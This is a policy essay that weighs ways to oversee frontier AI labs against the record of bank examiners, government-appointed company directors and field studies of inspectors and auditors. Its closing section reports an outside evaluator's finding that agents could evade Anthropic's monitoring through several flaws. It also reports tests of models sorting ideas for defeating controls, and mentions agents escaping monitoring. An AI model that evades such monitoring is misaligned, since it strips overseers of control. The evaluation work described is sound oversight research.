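In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) about Silicon Valley Bank, one witness compared modern examinations to management consulting. The witness argued that examiners already had considerable powers and needed to aim them at the main risks to a bank's finances. The OCC's own reviewers had made a similar criticism of the Wells Fargo team, saying it paid too much attention to the bank's processes and too little to the information they produced.

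Yet the Wells Fargo case also shows where the objection goes too far. The examiners should have looked past the process to the complaints themselves, but those complaints were about staff cheating customers, and a supervisor who looked only for threats to the bank's finances could have missed them. Secrecy helped the bank as well as the examiners, since customers had no way of knowing that the OCC had asked about 700 complaints in 2010. An AI supervisor could meet the fairer part of the objection by publishing its standards, ranking its findings by seriousness and giving labs a quick appeal to someone outside the inspection team.

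### Support from Washington

After the financial crisis, politicians wanted tougher supervision and funded it. By 2015 the Federal Reserve had about 4,500 supervisory staff, roughly 50% more than before the crisis, as Lucca and Townsend note. Political support for tougher supervision later faded. Under the first Trump administration, the OCC dropped its plan to move examiners out of the banks, Bloomberg News reported.

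Regulators have pulled back much further since 2025. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced a plan to cut the staff of the Board's supervision division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. The plan doesn't cover most examiners, who work for the regional Reserve Banks, but the division sets policy for them and has to back them when a bank resists. The OCC and the Federal Reserve also stopped examining banks for reputation risk in 2025. According to the OCC, the Wells Fargo team should have been assessing customer complaints as part of that risk.

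A narrower test for matters requiring attention came in November 2026. It would still have let examiners act on Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to interest rates. The 2010 demand that Wells Fargo improve its complaints system would probably have failed the test, at least until someone checked the complaints and found the forged signatures. Wells Fargo made about $22 billion in 2016, so the $185 million in fines was hardly material to its finances.

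Officials made all these changes without a new act of Congress, and no bank had to win over an examiner. An AI lab with political influence could similarly weaken its inspectors by getting the agency to employ fewer of them or require more proof of harm. To prevent this, Congress would have to put both the test for harm and a minimum number of inspectors in the statute.

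## The record of directors appointed by governments

A board seat written into a company's charter might be harder for officials to weaken than a bank examiner's powers have been, and its holder would sit with the people who can overrule the managers. The US government has appointed directors to the boards of private companies since the 1860s, and that long record can be used to check this.

### The case for public directors

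The best-known plan for public directors came from Christopher Stone, a law professor, in *Where the Law Ends* (1975). Stone thought fines did little to change how large companies behave. Hirschtick (1976) explains in *The Conscience of a Corporation*, a review of the book, that a fine falls on the company and rarely on the managers who made the decision. Bad news also tends not to reach the top, because staff want to protect their superiors or avoid annoying them.

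Stone wanted a new federal commission to appoint "general public directors" to the largest American companies, which numbered 262 on 1973 figures. The directors would work half-time and have a staff, and their nine main functions would include checking that the company obeyed the law and running a hotline for whistleblowers. The hotline may be the most valuable part of the plan, since insiders exposed what the resident inspectors had missed at Peach Bottom and Millstone.

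Stone also proposed "special public directors" with a narrower job. A court or agency would send one to a company that had repeatedly broken the law, or to companies in an industry with a serious problem, such as the health of asbestos workers. Such a director is closer to what an AI lab would need, because they could spend all their time on, say, security and internal deployment. Stone also wanted the law to define certain jobs inside companies, such as a vice-president for environmental affairs, and to make the people in them liable for doing them badly. A public director would then know whom to question.

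Hirschtick's only criticism of the general directors is that Stone asked them to do so much. Stone saw the difficulty, but thought they would be worth having even if they only served as a nagging reminder of the company's obligations. That is a very low standard, since a purely symbolic director invites the co-optation that Selznick described.

Alfred Conard, another law professor, was more guarded than Stone. He opened *Reflections on Public Interest Directors* (1977) by conceding that the idea's time might not yet have come, but said that lawyers could no longer ignore it and should work out why and how far they supported it.

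Elson and Goossen (2016) are against government directors. They say the appointee is in a "precarious position" because a government has very different objectives from other investors, who may stop trusting the board to look after them. One of their examples is Volkswagen, where the German state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of the votes and two seats on the supervisory board. The state badly wants to keep the company's factories open. Its seats did not prevent Volkswagen from fitting millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, which American regulators made public in 2015.

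That October, Stephan Weil, the state's premier and a Volkswagen director, let the company review a speech about the scandal before he gave it to the state parliament. Weil later said he did this to get the legal facts right and that the criticism stayed in. Even so, as a director he had a duty to protect the company he was speaking to the public about.

### Five seats at the Union Pacific

In the 1860s Congress gave the Union Pacific land and lent it government bonds to build the eastern part of the first railway across the American West. To protect the public's investment, an 1864 law let the President appoint five of the company's twenty directors. These five could not own shares in the company. Every committee of the board had to include at least one of them, and they had to inspect the line and answer questions from the Secretary of the Interior. Few government directors since have had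 such a strong mandate, but the board they were supposed to watch set their pay.

The company's leaders still overcharged it enormously, as Davis (1894) describes in *The Union Pacific Railway*. Thomas Durant, the vice-president, expected to make his money from building the line, not from running it. In 1864 he had a ferry employee named Hoxie offer to build the first hundred miles for $50,000 a mile. Durant's "confidential man" signed the offer on Hoxie's behalf. The contract passed to Durant and his partners, and then to a construction company called Crédit Mobilier, which had the same shareholders as the railway, so they collected the profit when the railway overpaid it.

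In 1867, after the owners quarrelled, the work moved to seven trustees under a new contract worth about $47 million. The trustees gathered the voting rights of shareholders who wanted a share of the profits, and agreed to support whichever directors the existing board nominated. A government director could therefore sit on every committee of the railway and still be absent when the trustees made the important decisions.

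According to Crédit Mobilier's bookkeepers, the railway paid $94 million for work that cost the contractors $51 million. Much of the payment was in bonds and shares worth less than their face value, so a congressional committee put the real profit at about $23 million. Davis thought the railway ended up with about four times the debt and shares it should have needed.

James Brooks, a congressman from New York who became a government director in October 1867, was among those who benefited. Soon afterwards, his son-in-law received Crédit Mobilier shares, which a House committee concluded really belonged to Brooks. In 1873 the House formally condemned both Brooks and Oakes Ames, the congressman and railway investor who had sold Crédit Mobilier shares to other members.

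The scandal became public largely because the owners quarreled again. Henry McComb, one of the trustees, sued for shares that he said Crédit Mobilier owed him. His evidence included letters in which Ames wrote of placing shares with politicians "where they will do most good to us".

The government directors also reported to Washington every year, and *Union Pacific Railway Company* records a president passing one of their reports to Congress. These reports gave the public more than a director's confidential vote would have, but their value depended on the directors' judgement. The company owed the government 5% of its net earnings once the line was complete. The Treasury dated completion to November 1869. The company dated it to October 1874, which would have spared it almost five years of payments, and the government directors agreed with the company. Davis calls the directors "obsequious",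 which is a little harsh because a commission appointed by the Interior Department had also settled on the 1874 date. The Supreme Court eventually held that the company could not deny that the line was complete in 1869, since it had claimed the last of its bonds that year.

The government directors were hindered more by having no staff who could trace a contract from Hoxie to Durant, and no place among the trustees, than by holding only a quarter of the seats. Even one director could have told the Secretary of the Interior about the contracts. An AI lab could create the same gap without meaning to evade oversight, by training its models in a subsidiary or joint venture where the government had no seat.

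### Three of fifteen at COMSAT

In 1962 Congress set up the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, a private company to run the American part of a global satellite system. Telephone and telegraph companies bought half the shares and elected six directors, and the other shareholders elected six more. The President appointed the last three with the Senate's consent.

AT&T, the telephone monopoly, had three of the seats. It was also COMSAT's main customer and, because it owned undersea cables, its main competitor. Nicholas Katzenbach, a Justice Department lawyer who helped design the law, said the public directors were meant to deal with this conflict of interest. He added in Seavey's *Interview with Nicholas Katzenbach* (1985) that they had seemed a good idea, but that he didn't know whether they really were. Another participant told the COMSAT History Project that the offer of presidential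 appointees had probably done more than anything else to break a deadlock in the Senate.

The law gave the three directors no duties of their own, and presidents tended to choose eminent people with other commitments. The White House (1975) announced the nominations of George Meany, the president of the AFL-CIO, America's main federation of trade unions, and Frederic Donner, a former head of General Motors. When Meany died, President Carter chose Thomas R. Donahue, another AFL-CIO officer, to succeed him (Carter, 1980, *Communications Satellite Corporation Nomination of Thomas R. Donahue*). A later nominee, Neal B. Freeman, was a media executive (The American Presidency Project, *Nomination of Neal B. Freeman To Be a Member of the Board*).

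These directors had enough information. Jerome Breslow, the company's secretary, recalled that until the late 1970s managers had to ask the board's permission to spend more than $100,000, even on equipment for a ground station. But it is hard to find anything that the President's appointees changed. Horace Moulton, one of AT&T's directors, was fond of Meany, who understood Congress better than anyone else on the board. But Moulton said in Seavey's *Interview with Horace Moulton* (1985) that Meany "never interfered in any way". Meany did oppose paying the directors an annual fee, but Moulton believed that the others had approved it at a meeting Meany missed.

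The board almost always agreed. In Safely and Seavey's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984), Breslow explained that managers sorted out objections beforehand or postponed the vote until they had resolved them. A public director could have improved a plan this way without it showing in the minutes, so the lack of recorded dissent is weak evidence that public directors had no influence. Still, the one policy dissent Breslow remembered came from a company executive, who disliked a partnership with IBM.

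Breslow had also heard about an unusually close vote from COMSAT's first years, when the President had appointed the entire board. Despite his presidential appointment, one director looked after the Chicago bank he ran by insisting that it handle COMSAT's share transfers. The bank got the job, and Breslow called the result a disaster for COMSAT.

Other arrangements did more than the public directors to address AT&T's conflict of interest. A committee of the board checked that contracts with AT&T were fair to COMSAT. COMSAT's president told the COMSAT History Project that directors from the telephone and telegraph companies stayed out of discussions about how to enter the domestic satellite market. Moulton denied that AT&T's directors had ever acted as competitors, although a director from another of these companies told the project that there was "no question" about the conflict. The Federal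 Communications Commission eventually removed the conflict by telling AT&T that it would have to sell its COMSAT shares if it wanted to expand in domestic satellites. AT&T sold them and left the board in 1973.

### Five of eighteen at Fannie Mae

Fannie Mae buys home loans from lenders, which gives them money to lend again. It was a private company with a public purpose, and the President appointed five of its eighteen directors. The law required these five to include people from housebuilding, mortgage lending and the property business, as well as someone with a record of representing consumers or poorer households. Three of the five could therefore come from industries that benefited when Fannie Mae grew.

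In May 2006 Fannie Mae's regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), reported that executives had manipulated the company's accounts for years to show smooth profits and earn their bonuses. It estimated that the company had overstated its profits by $10.6 billion. Franklin Raines, the chief executive, had received more than $90 million between 1998 and 2003, over half of it tied to hitting profit targets. OFHEO found that the board had failed to stay sufficiently informed or to act independently of Raines and the other executives. The company paid $400 million in penalties.

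The presidential appointees read much the same papers as the elected directors and missed the same problem. They had no special task that might have led them to examine the accounts more closely, and no staff to help them do so. The Bush administration argued that the appointees owed their duty to the shareholders, just as the other directors did, while their presence encouraged investors to believe that the government stood behind the company. It stopped filling the seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in 2008.

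OFHEO's examiners were also late. They did not begin the investigation that uncovered the fraud at Fannie Mae until 2003, after an accounting scandal at its smaller rival, Freddie Mac. But unlike the five directors, they had an examiner's legal powers and could publish what they found.

### Did anyone write about the successes?

As with nuclear inspectors, the failures are better known than the successes, and a company has good reason not to publicize a bad idea that a director talked its managers out of. Governments also tend to appoint directors to companies that have received public money or a monopoly, where cheating is tempting. Companies without government directors have committed fraud too, including Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after falsifying its accounts.

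We therefore can't tell from these cases how often government directors fail, or whether the companies would have done better without them. That would require comparing similar companies with and without such directors, which the bank bailouts later made possible. The cases are better evidence of why a particular seat achieved so little. COMSAT is useful because it had no great scandal, yet its public directors still seem to have done very little of the job Katzenbach had in mind.

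### Directors who guard military secrets

The US government designs board seats much more carefully when it is worried about military secrets. A company needs a security clearance to do classified work, and a foreign owner might use its control of an American contractor to obtain secrets. The Defense Department therefore requires foreign-owned contractors doing this work to sign an agreement that limits what the owner can do.

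Under a "special security agreement", the foreign owner of an American company can keep its own representatives on the company's board, but outside directors must outnumber them. The outside directors are US citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the company or its owner, and the government must approve each one. BAE Systems, a British arms maker, runs its main American business this way. Under a stricter "proxy agreement", government-approved proxy holders, usually three, sit on the board and cast nearly all of the owner's votes. The owner keeps a say only in a few big decisions, such as selling the business.

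The approved directors sit on the board's permanent security committee. They oversee visits and communications between the company and its owner, with help from a security officer on the company's staff. Each year the company reports on how well it has kept to the agreement, and the directors meet officials from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The agency also inspects the company and can take away its clearance, which would end its classified work.

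This is close to what Stone wanted from a special public director, plus a board majority and an inspecting agency. The directors' loyalties are also less divided than usual, because the owner has accepted the limits in advance and a company that depends on defence contracts usually does better if it protects secrets. An AI lab would have similar reasons to let approved directors oversee the security of its model weights. It would have much less reason to let them delay a profitable release, unless the government made that a condition of something the lab needed.

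It is hard to tell how well the arrangement works, because both the leaks that happen and the ones it prevents are mostly secret. In 2005 the GAO warned that the Defense Department could not ensure that its oversight of these contractors was sufficient, partly because it did not collect the information it needed to judge this.

### Observers at the bailed-out banks

During the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury began buying preferred shares in hundreds of banks. If a bank missed six quarterly dividends, the Treasury could appoint up to two directors. It usually asked first to send a board observer, and dozens of banks agreed.

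Observers could tell the Treasury what they had heard, which helped it judge how much trouble a bank was in and whether its board was coping. The directors it later appointed were private citizens with the usual duty to the bank, and they could vote but were not there to report back to the Treasury. Neither the observers nor the directors told the public anything. Researchers have since measured how the appointed directors affected the banks.

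The government often did not need a formal board seat at the largest companies. In 2009 the White House dismissed the chief executive of General Motors and signalled that it would help replace most of the directors, according to Stanford Law School's *The Directors Guild*. The Treasury also encouraged Citigroup and Bank of America to change their boards. Officials had more influence than a few board votes would have given them because these companies needed public money.

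The public could easily miss a government's influence over a company's board. Fisher points out in *When the Government Attempts to Change the Board, Investors Should Know* that the government effectively hired and fired directors at Bank of America and the insurer AIG without making any of the securities filings that a private investor would have had to make. A government that put informal pressure on an AI lab's board could be just as hard to hold to account.

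Kraakman and Gilson, in *What Does the Government Know About Choosing Corporate Directors*, proposed that an independent non-profit body should find and screen candidates for director. They worried that search firms working for the government would favour people who put the government's interests first. Their proposal makes sense for their goal of well-run companies. But a government that wants to know what an AI lab is doing may want a director who puts its interests first, although such a person would also be more likely to follow a minister's wishes on other matters.

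### A veto at US Steel and a stake at Intel

In June 2025 Nippon Steel of Japan bought US Steel for about $14.9 billion. To get the deal approved, the companies gave the US government a golden share, a share with special rights that lets the government appoint one independent director. US Steel also needs the President's consent for certain decisions, such as moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, sending jobs abroad, cutting promised investments or closing plants before agreed dates.

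The government's veto proved useful within three months. In September, US Steel told about 800 workers in Granite City, Illinois, that their mill would stop processing steel slabs but that it would keep paying them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, warned the chief executive that President Trump would use the golden share to prevent this, and the company backed down. In press accounts, the government's director played no part in the dispute.

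None of the earlier cases shows a government right changing a company's decision so quickly. But the decisions that need consent mainly concern jobs and investment. In August 2025 an explosion at US Steel's coke plant in Clairton, Pennsylvania, killed two workers, and ordinary inspectors remained responsible for safety there. A golden share in an AI lab would need to name the safety decisions it covered, such as releasing a model or using it internally. It would also matter who held the veto. At US Steel the rights belong to Trump or his nominee while he is president, and afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce departments, so nobody independent of the administration decides when to use them.

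Intel, the chipmaker, is almost the opposite case. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already promised or awarded. It received no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two weeks earlier, when the government had no stake, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan kept his job after meeting Trump.

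The US government paid $20.47 a share for its stake in Intel, and within months the price had risen far above that. The government now gains when Intel's shares rise, so it has a financial reason to avoid doing anything that would lower their price. A government with a large stake in an AI lab would have the same reason to hesitate before stopping a release.

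## Statistical studies and field experiments

Case histories can't show how much difference an overseer makes, so researchers compare similar companies that received different amounts of oversight, ideally for reasons unrelated to how safe the companies were. Otherwise, the comparison can be badly misleading. Bank supervisors, for example, spend extra time on the banks that worry them, so careless researchers would find more trouble at closely supervised banks and might conclude that supervision caused it.

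### The supervisors who wouldn't move to Dallas

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. The bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, covered five states, including Texas. In September 1983 it moved to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach, and it offered its staff rather stingy relocation packages. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned. Most of those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants, and only two field supervisors remained to cover almost 500 savings and loans across 550,000 square miles.

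*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) uses this mishap as a natural experiment, comparing federally chartered savings and loans in the district with those elsewhere, before and after the move. Both groups had to follow the same federal rules, but those in the district suddenly had almost nobody checking them. Examinations there fell by 28%, and many of the rest lasted only part of a day instead of several days.

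After the move, the district's savings and loans put more money into riskier property investments, such as commercial buildings and land development. The share of their assets in these investments rose by about 3.5 percentage points more than it did elsewhere, and by the end of 1985 the difference was over 7 points. They also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, seemed to improve slightly because they used more accounting tricks, so anyone who supervised them only by reading their reports could have thought they were getting safer. Without the tricks, their capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to the others.

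Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse caused about 24 extra failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. The estimate is rough because they measured how strongly each kind of risk predicted failure in other districts and applied the results to this one. Failed savings and loans in the district were also about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have been short of capital a year before closing. With so few supervisors, insolvent firms could stay open and lose more money.

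The results barely change when Kandrac and Schlusche leave out Texas, where a property boom and then an oil bust might otherwise explain them. They also find the same pattern when they compare Arkansas with Missouri, neither of which depended much on oil. Similar commercial banks in the district had different supervisors and did not take more risk. The study is about as convincing as one can be without random assignment.

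The risky investments stopped growing in early 1986, when the other districts promised to send 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations. These examiners knew nothing about the local firms, so supervisors apparently don't need years at one company to restrain it. Newcomers might take longer to be useful at an AI lab, because a risky use of a model doesn't appear on a balance sheet the way a risky loan does.

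The study shows what happens when supervision almost disappears for two years, but it provides much less evidence about the effects of partial cuts, such as the NRC's reduction in routine inspections.

### A big bank in a small district

The Federal Reserve's twelve districts have kept the same borders since the 1910s, even as the banks inside them changed. At the end of 2014, the largest bank company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A medium-sized bank can therefore be one of the most important in its district, or one that senior supervisors seldom think about, depending on where it is headquartered.

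In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) examined supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014. They found that roughly the top five companies in each district got more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity and riskiness would predict. They then matched each one with two similar companies that ranked lower in other districts, and compared the companies' performance from 1991 to 2014.

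The companies that got more attention from supervisors had about 25% fewer bad loans as a share of lending, though this result met only the loosest of the usual standards for statistical significance. Their profits were also about 40% less volatile. They grew as fast as the other companies and were as profitable. The difference in risk was largest in bad times, when a failure would do the most harm. Hirtle and colleagues calculate that 20% more supervisory hours goes with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings.

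A top-ranked bank in its district may differ from its matches in ways that no database records, such as having the best local customers. The study also doesn't show what supervisors did with the extra hours. It excludes the largest banks, because a bank the size of JPMorgan has no equivalent that ranks low in another district. The largest closely supervised bank in the comparison had assets of just under $100 billion. Frontier AI labs are more like the excluded banks, since they are few and each is unusual.

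Federal Reserve researchers wrote both studies, and the Federal Reserve has an interest in showing that supervision works. Kandrac and Schlusche, however, studied a different agency. Hirtle and colleagues used confidential time records, so outsiders would struggle to repeat that part of their work.

### Inspection by lottery

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety rules, has randomly chosen some of the workplaces it inspects. This avoids the problem that inspectors normally go where they expect trouble.

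In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones. The Department of Labor, in a review with the same title, reports that injuries fell by an average of 9.5% after an inspection and that the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. Sales, employment and the firms' chances of survival did not change. The department rates the evidence as only moderate because the researchers did not have the list from which OSHA had drawn the workplaces. They had to build their own comparison group, and so lost part of the benefit of random selection.

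The same researchers then studied a federal programme for which they did have the lists, covering 13,251 unusually dangerous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. The effect was smaller. The foundation Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports in its summary, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, that each inspection reduced injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by about 4%, or 0.8 injuries, over four years. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce an effect at least this large about 7% of the time, so the foundation calls the result highly suggestive rather than strong. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented.

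That estimate is conservative, because within three years OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces the lottery had not selected. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), puts the benefit at 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a 9% reduction. It also estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to help most. Choosing the workplaces with the highest expected number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

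The OSHA inspections were one-off visits. Their effects were modest but lasted for years, and they did no detectable damage to the businesses. An inspector based in the building might achieve more, but none of the studies tests this.

### Twice the visits, slightly cleaner plants

More inspection doesn't always help much. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to inspect some factories more often. The experiment covered 960 heavily polluting plants, according to the research centre J-PAL. The researchers randomly chose 481 for extra visits. Each would get at least one inspection a year, plus a two-in-three chance of another in each of the remaining three quarters.

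The number of inspections more than doubled. In an early version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that the regulator was also more than twice as likely to cite these plants for breaking pollution standards. But the plants complied only slightly better than before, so an agency that judged itself by its visits and citations would have overstated its success.

Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. Without the experiment, the regulator visited half the plants less than once a year, while a plant it expected to be among the dirtiest might get ten visits. The experiment assigned the extra visits at random, so many went to plants that the regulator would have left alone. The researchers estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a mathematical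 model they fitted to the experiment and is less certain than the experimental result. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so even the inspections it chose could have been better targeted.

Economists who write about regulatory capture disagree over how much to trust an inspector's judgement. The Gujarat results favour letting inspectors decide where to look. An agency could visit every frontier lab because there are so few, but its inspectors would still have to choose among thousands of experiments, logs and internal agents. Requiring them to check every system equally often would probably waste most of their time.

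If inspectors have complete freedom to choose what they check, one who is too fond of the lab can pick harmless logs. Inspectors who look only where they expect trouble also never learn how much they are missing elsewhere. An AI agency could address both problems by letting inspectors choose most of the systems they check and selecting the rest at random. The random checks would catch fewer faults, but they would give the agency an unbiased estimate of how common a fault is.

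### Auditors who work for the polluter

Gujarat also requires some plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and send the results to the regulator. On paper, the state had sensible safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit.

Plants shopped around for lenient auditors. Some reports sold for as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) used independent checks at ordinary plants and found that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the invented figures were just below the limit, where they looked plausible.

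The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and changed four things for a randomly chosen half of them.

- A plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning.
- From the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

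Auditors at these plants became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some auditors worked for both groups of plants at once and were more truthful in the reformed group, so the reform did not simply bring in more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The dirtiest plants cut it most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

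The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every reformed plant got all of them. Central payment alone might have done little. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped, but it is weaker than their other evidence because it comes from comparing the two years. An AI lab would also be much harder to check than a chimney, because two experts who test the same model for dangerous behaviour may honestly disagree, whereas two engineers who measure the same smoke should get similar numbers.

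Even so, the Gujarat result is a reason to worry about the auditors that six AI companies have promised the White House they will hire. A lab that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one, as Gujarat's plants could. Bank examiners are better protected because banks pay their fees to the agency and can't choose their examiners.

### The auditor who comes back

Most evidence that overseers become more lenient with familiarity is anecdotal, such as the stories about the New York Fed. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) measured something close to this effect in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company conducted all the audits for brands that bought the factories' goods.

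Audit teams reported 4% fewer violations (about 6.2 instead of 6.5) when they included someone who had audited the factory before. They reported 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the brand. The researchers accounted for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next, but they could not see the true number of violations. Returning auditors may therefore have found fewer partly because factories had fixed the things those particular auditors looked for.

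A 4% drop is small, but these auditors only visited, while a resident inspector may stay at one plant for years. The drop might grow over that time, or the inspector's knowledge of the plant might make up for it.

The auditing company's data also give some reason to be careful about rotation. Teams with more experienced auditors reported more violations, though each further year of experience added less. Moving inspectors between sites keeps that general experience, but forcing them out of the job after a few years would lose it. Teams with more training also reported more violations, and mixed-gender teams reported 7% more than all-male ones. Surprise visits found only slightly more violations than announced ones, and the difference could have been due to chance.

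### Taking turns at the same bank

Examiners who apply the same rules to the same bank can still reach different conclusions. Since the 1990s, US law has required state and federal examiners to alternate at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on the bank's condition, so neither group should systematically examine banks in worse years.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013) that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then undid some of this by raising ratings more often. The two disagreed most about the quality of a bank's management, the part of the rating that depends most on judgement. An inspector at an AI lab would have to rely on judgement even more.

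Under the tougher federal examiners, the banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and made smaller profits. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to the federal ones also had more bank failures. This comparison is weaker evidence, because states differ in many other ways, but individual banks with a larger gap between their state and federal ratings were also more likely to fail later.

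Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks. The best predictor of leniency was local unemployment, with state regulators most lenient when the local economy was weak. They seem to have been acting more to protect their state than to benefit themselves. They also had less money and fewer skilled staff.

An inspector at an AI lab could likewise refuse every favour from the lab and still go easy on it because the country's growth seemed to depend on the lab. Rotating inspectors between labs would not help, since they would all work for the same government.

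One possible remedy is a second overseer who answers to somebody else, such as a foreign partner's agency. A second overseer is useful in addition to the first, but could be harmful if the two take turns. Banks used to face both sets of examiners every cycle, and supervision became more lenient when the examiners began alternating.

### Where tough regulators go next

If officials go easy on banks to get jobs there, fewer should move to banks when enforcement is strict. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested this with about 34,000 CVs that current and former regulators posted on a networking website. They compared job moves with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, in each state and year.

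Lucca and colleagues found that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, and that more people joined the agencies at those times too. They suggest that banks value former regulators for understanding the rules, and value them more when the rules are strictly enforced. This could tempt regulators to make rules needlessly complicated, which is a different problem from leniency.

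The researchers admit that their test is somewhat naive. It uses statewide totals, so it could not detect a single examiner who softened a report in the hope of a job offer. It also covers only people who put their CVs online. But together with the findings about alternating examiners, it suggests that the revolving door matters less than is commonly thought, which weakens the case for a three-year ban on working in the industry.

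Keeping good regulators may be a bigger problem than preventing them from doing favours for the companies they oversee. More educated regulators left sooner, and the average stay got shorter. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. An AI agency could lose its best inspectors just as they became useful.

### The missing test of directors

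No study compares embedded supervisors with government directors at the same companies. All the research above is about inspectors, examiners and auditors, so it can't show that they oversee companies better than a government director would.

The 2008 bank bailouts offer the most promising comparison for government-appointed directors. The Treasury could appoint them only after a bank had missed six dividends, so a study could compare banks that missed six with banks that missed five. However, a bank could avoid missing a sixth if it was healthy enough to pay, or if it disliked the idea of government appointees enough to find the money. The two groups would then differ before any director arrived. If a bank paid to keep directors out, that payment would itself be an effect of the threat of appointment.

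Even then, the observers who usually came first might deserve some of the credit for any improvement. All these banks also already had examiners, so a study of them could show what a director adds to an examiner, but a director at an AI lab with no public inspector would be in a very different position.

German law gives workers' representatives seats on the supervisory boards of many companies, so they are much easier to study than government directors. But they are a poor stand-in for government directors because they represent employees, and an AI lab's employees, many of whom own shares in it, may want a profitable release as much as investors do.

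### Disasters too rare to count

Bad loans, injuries and illegal pollution are common enough to study statistically. Hirtle and colleagues had too few bank failures in their sample to study them properly. Catastrophes at AI labs would presumably be rarer still, and there are only a handful of labs to observe.

Suppose that ten labs each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, and that inspectors would cut this to 0.5%. That would be a huge achievement, but it would raise the chance of ten years without a catastrophe only from about 37% to 61%. Ten such years would therefore be only slight evidence that the inspectors had helped, and the same would be true of directors.

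Studies of smaller harms can fill this gap only if whatever reduces the smaller harms also reduces the large ones. Sometimes it does. The risky loans that spread after the supervisors left Little Rock were the same loans that later sank savings and loans. But Short and colleagues also mention a factory in Pakistan that passed an audit of its working conditions in 2012, weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of people, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. Those hazards clearly violated the standard that the auditors had just certified, whereas a dangerous ability in a new model might not be covered by any standard yet.

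An AI agency could still run useful experiments on frequent lapses, such as agents escaping monitoring or security warnings going unanswered. It could randomly choose which of a lab's internal systems its inspectors reviewed first, then check whether those systems had fewer lapses a few months later. If they did, the agency would know that inspection changed how the lab behaved. It would still have to argue, on engineering rather than statistical grounds, that those lapses were the ones that could lead to a catastrophe.

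## Outside evaluators inside AI labs, and proposals for public supervisors

Frontier AI labs have already invited outsiders to inspect them from within. In 2026 METR carried out one assessment at Anthropic and two at OpenAI, the latter two with Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems under control. At most three people took part in each assessment, and none had public powers, but these pilots are the closest thing yet to a trial of resident inspection at a lab.

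### Three weeks at Anthropic

David Rein, a METR employee, tested Anthropic's agent monitoring in March. Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems, and its staff answered his questions throughout. He wrote a 26-page report for the company, and only some of METR's staff saw even a redacted version. METR (2026) published a short notice in March and fuller findings in May.

Rein found several ways an agent could have avoided monitoring, and suspected that the system had at least five to 20 basic flaws that agents could exploit. He expected the monitoring to catch some attacks by a model working against its developer, probably within days or weeks, but not all of them. Anthropic fixed one flaw within 24 hours and had patched some others by the time of the March notice. METR judged that none of the flaws severely undermined the main claims in a risk report Anthropic had published.

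Much of the reassuring evidence depended on the models being weak. In one test, models had to sort 32 ideas for defeating Anthropic's controls into good and bad. The best model got 59% right, compared with 50% for guessing and about 90% for a human researcher who sorted a sample of 12. Rein also wrote that much of his confidence rested on the agents not knowing how the monitoring worked.

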